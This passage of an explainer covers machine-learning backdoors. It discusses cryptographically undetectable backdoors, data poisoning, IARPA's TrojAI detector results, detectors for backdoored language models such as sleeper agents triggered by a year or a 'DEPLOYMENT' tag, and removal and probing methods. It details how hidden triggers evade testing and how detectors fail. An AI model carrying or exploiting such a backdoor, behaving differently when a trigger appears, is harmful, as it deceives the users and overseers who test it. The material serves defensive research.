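The left side holds with the audit's stated confidence, and the right side holds if the proof is correct and the program follows it. If the audit's figure is higher than the proven one, the claim is false. If it is lower, the true value could be anywhere between the two, or above the proven value if the audit missed a fault. An audit can miss a fault because it tries only a few records and attacks, while the guarantee covers all possible ones. If Tramèr and colleagues had failed to detect their mislabelled digit, another image might still have exposed the fault.

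Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that discards records the model flags as suspicious during training. In tests with planted images (canaries), the filter reduced the audited *ε* to about zero with little loss of accuracy, but it did not change the proven *ε*. They acknowledge that either the filter improves privacy or current audits miss some leakage. They also designed canaries to get past the filter, and the filtered models still did better than unfiltered ones. But a filter that removes canaries may do little to protect an ordinary customer whose conversation does not look suspicious. Some defences for image classifiers have similarly looked strong because they disrupted the attack without removing the weakness.

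The number of training runs also limits which claims an audit can refute. Suppose a training procedure is so faulty that an attack detects the record every time and never produces a false positive. With 1,000 models of each kind, the upper end of the confidence interval for the FPR is still 0.37%, so the audit can show only that *ε* is at least 5.6. Refuting a developer's claim that *ε* is 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

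## Backdoors that inspection of a model may not reveal

Suppose the marketplace downloads its photo classifier from another company instead of training it. The engineers can read every parameter and run the model on any photo. They want to know whether the model has a backdoor, for example one that makes it label any pistol "toy" when a small yellow sticker appears in the corner of the photo.

If the supplier had added steps to the network's architecture, the engineers could easily find them by comparing the architecture with the published design. A backdoor in the parameters is much harder to find, because a tampered parameter is just another number among millions.

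### Why ordinary test photos miss the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with exact colours. The patch contains 27 numbers with 256 possible values each, so a random patch has a 1 in 256²⁷ chance of matching it, or about 1 in 10⁶⁵.

A real photo could activate the backdoor by accident, since real photos are not random and something close to the trigger may be enough. Even if one photo in a million contained a suitable yellow shape, a test set of 10,000 photos would have only about a 1% chance of including one. The engineers would need about 3 million photos for a 95% chance. A single hit would also be easy to overlook, because a classifier that is 96% accurate makes about 400 ordinary errors on 10,000 photos.

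A trigger can look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a language model that changes its behaviour depending on the current year given in its instructions. A tester who always uses today's date would not activate a backdoor set for next year.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a better test could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

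They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from one that the same training method produced honestly. If the test *A* outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, this means

|Pr[A(tampered model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]| ≈ 0.

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the model's size. The difference must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. A tester with unlimited computing power might still succeed, and the definition gives no exact guarantee for a model of a particular size.

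Under black-box undetectability, *A* can only query the model. Under white-box undetectability, it also receives the architecture and all the parameters.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues base their black-box backdoor on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

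The attacker adds a signature check alongside the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. The model contains the public key but not the secret key.

The original model and the tampered one give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so a tester who found an input on which they differed would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who can read the model's code. That tester might notice the signature check, though, so the guarantee of undetectability covers only black-box tests. Seeing other people's altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

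This construction works for any classifier, assuming only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

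h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The method draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random from a bell curve and keeps them fixed, so training chooses only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker uses the agreed data and training program but draws the random numbers from a different distribution, one that looks like a bell curve with a hidden regularity. Because of this regularity, adding the secret key to an input reverses the signs of the cosine terms and therefore the model's decision.

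The rest of the training follows the normal procedure, so a test that recognised the tampered model would also distinguish the two distributions. Earlier work had shown that distinguishing them is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

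Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It relies on the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a large group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

Neither construction applies to the marketplace's classifier or a modern language model, because training adjusts every layer of those models. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these white-box backdoors could survive further training. Anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can subtract the original from the altered input to get the white-box backdoor's key, then use it on any other input. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

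The results also limit tests for adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

### Cryptographic results in 2026

AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, but the published ones do not refute these assumptions. In July, SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had recovered a secret key from HAWK-256, a reduced test version of a lattice-based signature scheme. The attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes failures in eight published constructions.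 All eight failures were in how the constructions used their underlying assumptions, not in the assumptions themselves.

The most relevant results are in four papers on lattices that Anthropic released at the end of November. One describes a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards, but the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

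OpenAI and Anthropic have also found weaknesses that they have not described publicly. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Breaking one signature scheme would not rule out the black-box backdoor, because an attacker could use another scheme. None of these published results concerns the planted clique problem.

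### Why poisoned data gives the defender a chance

Most known attacks plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data instead of tampering with random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot give the attacker the same advantage if the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels.

The proof treats planting a backdoor as a learning problem. The attacker labels some examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and training produces a model that applies this rule to new inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot plant it either. This argument does not cover the backdoors from 2022, because the attacker plants them through the random numbers or the model's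 parameters.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither rose above chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

This is of limited help to the marketplace, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger. Before an attack, the engineers have no such examples and do not know what to look for.

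### TrojAI's 19,264 models

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, measured how well detectors work without such examples. It planted known faults and recorded which tools found them, as TESTABLE did with its catalogue of PHP patterns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

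In each round, research teams received labelled models for developing their detectors. They submitted the detectors to NIST, which ran them without internet access on hidden models. The organisers had to make the models accurate and reasonably robust, because ordinary errors and adversarial examples can look like backdoors. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, calculates statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the singular values of each layer's parameters, then trains a classifier on them to separate clean models from tampered ones. The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can reorder them without changing what the network does.

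Trigger inversion searches for a patch or phrase that makes the model give one chosen output for many different inputs. If the search finds one that is suspiciously effective, the detector reports a backdoor. Clean models can also have such patches, and in object detection, a patch that nobody planted could work more than half the time.

The table compares one team's weight analysis with the best reported trigger inversion in seven rounds. Here, the AUC measures how well a method ranks tampered models above clean ones.

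| Models in the round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simple game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | not given |
| Randomised version of the game, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
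| Language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is fast, but it did worse on larger models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes. Trigger inversion handled larger models better but needed much more computation. Some older scanners took about 50 hours to check one object-detection model, while one round of testing allowed 10 minutes.

The perfect score on language models comes from a hidden test set of 12 models. A detector that misclassified one model in ten would still get all 12 right 28% of the time.

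### Unfamiliar models and weaker backdoors

The organisers also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the others. Another team's third-round detectors also worked on the second round, but none worked well on the fourth. Its later detectors generalised better. Detectors built for image models could not run on text models without substantial changes.

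A separate analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture or source data but extremely sensitive to the model's training settings and the characteristics of the trigger, both of which an attacker can choose.

An attacker also doesn't need a trigger that works every time, since a seller can upload several photos with the yellow sticker. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on models that the organisers had left out because their triggers were too unreliable. For question answering, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For language models, they tested four detectors that had perfect scores on the original models, and the worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing. This test again used only 12 tampered models, so it shows that a detector with a perfect score can do much worse on models with less reliable triggers, but not how often this happens.

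TrojAI's organisers mostly planted backdoors by poisoning the training data or fine-tuning a model (training it further), so its scores do not contradict the theory. If the lattice assumption is true, any feasible detector would have an AUC of about 0.5 on the random-feature backdoor, however well it did in TrojAI.

### Detectors for language models

BAIT, the trigger-inversion program that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries different words as the start of a response and follows the most likely continuations. Training a model on a fixed malicious sentence makes each word in the sentence strongly predict the next, even without the trigger, so an unusually predictable continuation suggests a backdoor. In a wider test on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the older methods.

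This approach depends on the response being much the same every time. If a backdoor makes the model write different insecure code for each request, there is no single sentence to find.

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

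A detector may not need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoors it tested. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detector found related prompts such as "deploy", but none of them activated the backdoor. A tester who only tried those prompts and read the answers would have missed the backdoor, although the prompts were a useful clue for further investigation.

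Other detectors monitor a model while it is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the model's answers with an expected baseline and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives. It tests one backdoored model and leaves other models and more complex backdoors to future work.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Engineers may not need to find a backdoor if they can make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues consider asking the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training program. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. This approach works if the supplier provides only computing power, but not if the customer also relies on the supplier to design the training.

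The engineers could instead train the model further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but this isn't guaranteed to work either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers. The larger network's gradient with respect to its parameters is zero for any loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

Another option is to average the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input. If the attacker's change is much smaller than the noise, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same answer. The engineers need to know how large a change to expect, because an attacker who knows the noise level can make a change too large for the noise to hide. A yellow sticker is a large change to a few pixels, so noise strong enough to hide it would probably ruin the photo.

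*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) compares removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has identified. It builds on a technique called random self-reducibility, which a linear function *f* illustrates:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose a model of *f* is wrong on 1% of inputs, including an input *x* that the attacker has chosen. The user picks *r* at random from a range in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, and runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*. Each of these is equally likely to be any input, so each answer is wrong only 1% of the time, and the difference between the answers is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *r* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The attacker's choice of *x* no longer matters because the model receives random inputs instead of *x*.

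For suitable tasks, this gives a mathematical guarantee even against undetectable backdoors. Photo classification is not a suitable task because it has no such formula. For example, adding a random image to a photo of a pistol does not produce two simpler photos whose labels could be used to work out the correct label for the original.

TrojAI tested more general repair methods. One of them, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then teaches it the normal task again with a small set of correct examples. The programme scored repairs by fidelity:

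fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

ASR is the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger. If a repair cuts the ASR from 90% to 9% and leaves the model with 90% of its original accuracy, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

On image classifiers, a method that corrects the network's internal activity scored 0.94 according to the report's text and 0.97 according to its results table. It had learned from 288 similar networks, half of them tampered. Language models were much harder to repair. In a leaderboard snapshot from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after the repair. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a slightly more hopeful account. It cites a specialised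 form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but it also describes ordinary safety training as unreliable for removing backdoors.

### Has interpretability made inspection easier?

Interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, have made known backdoors easier to study. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, and found features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the switch, so removing one might leave the backdoor working.

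Reese and colleagues, who already had the trigger, found that sparse autoencoders had difficulty isolating a backdoor without labelled examples. They had more success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. When the planted response immediately followed the trigger during training, the probes' best AUCs averaged 0.998. The average fell to 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text.

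Showing people a reconstructed trigger has had mixed results. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from a list of eight options. With images from one of TrojAI's tools, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, fewer than expected from guessing. The tool had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition.

Some probes do not need examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that were trained on general contrasting statements and detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. These probes detect the internal activity that accompanies the bad behaviour, so they work only once an input has activated the backdoor. If such a probe worked on the marketplace's classifier, the engineers would have to keep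 it running on the live site, because their test photos would probably never contain the yellow sticker.
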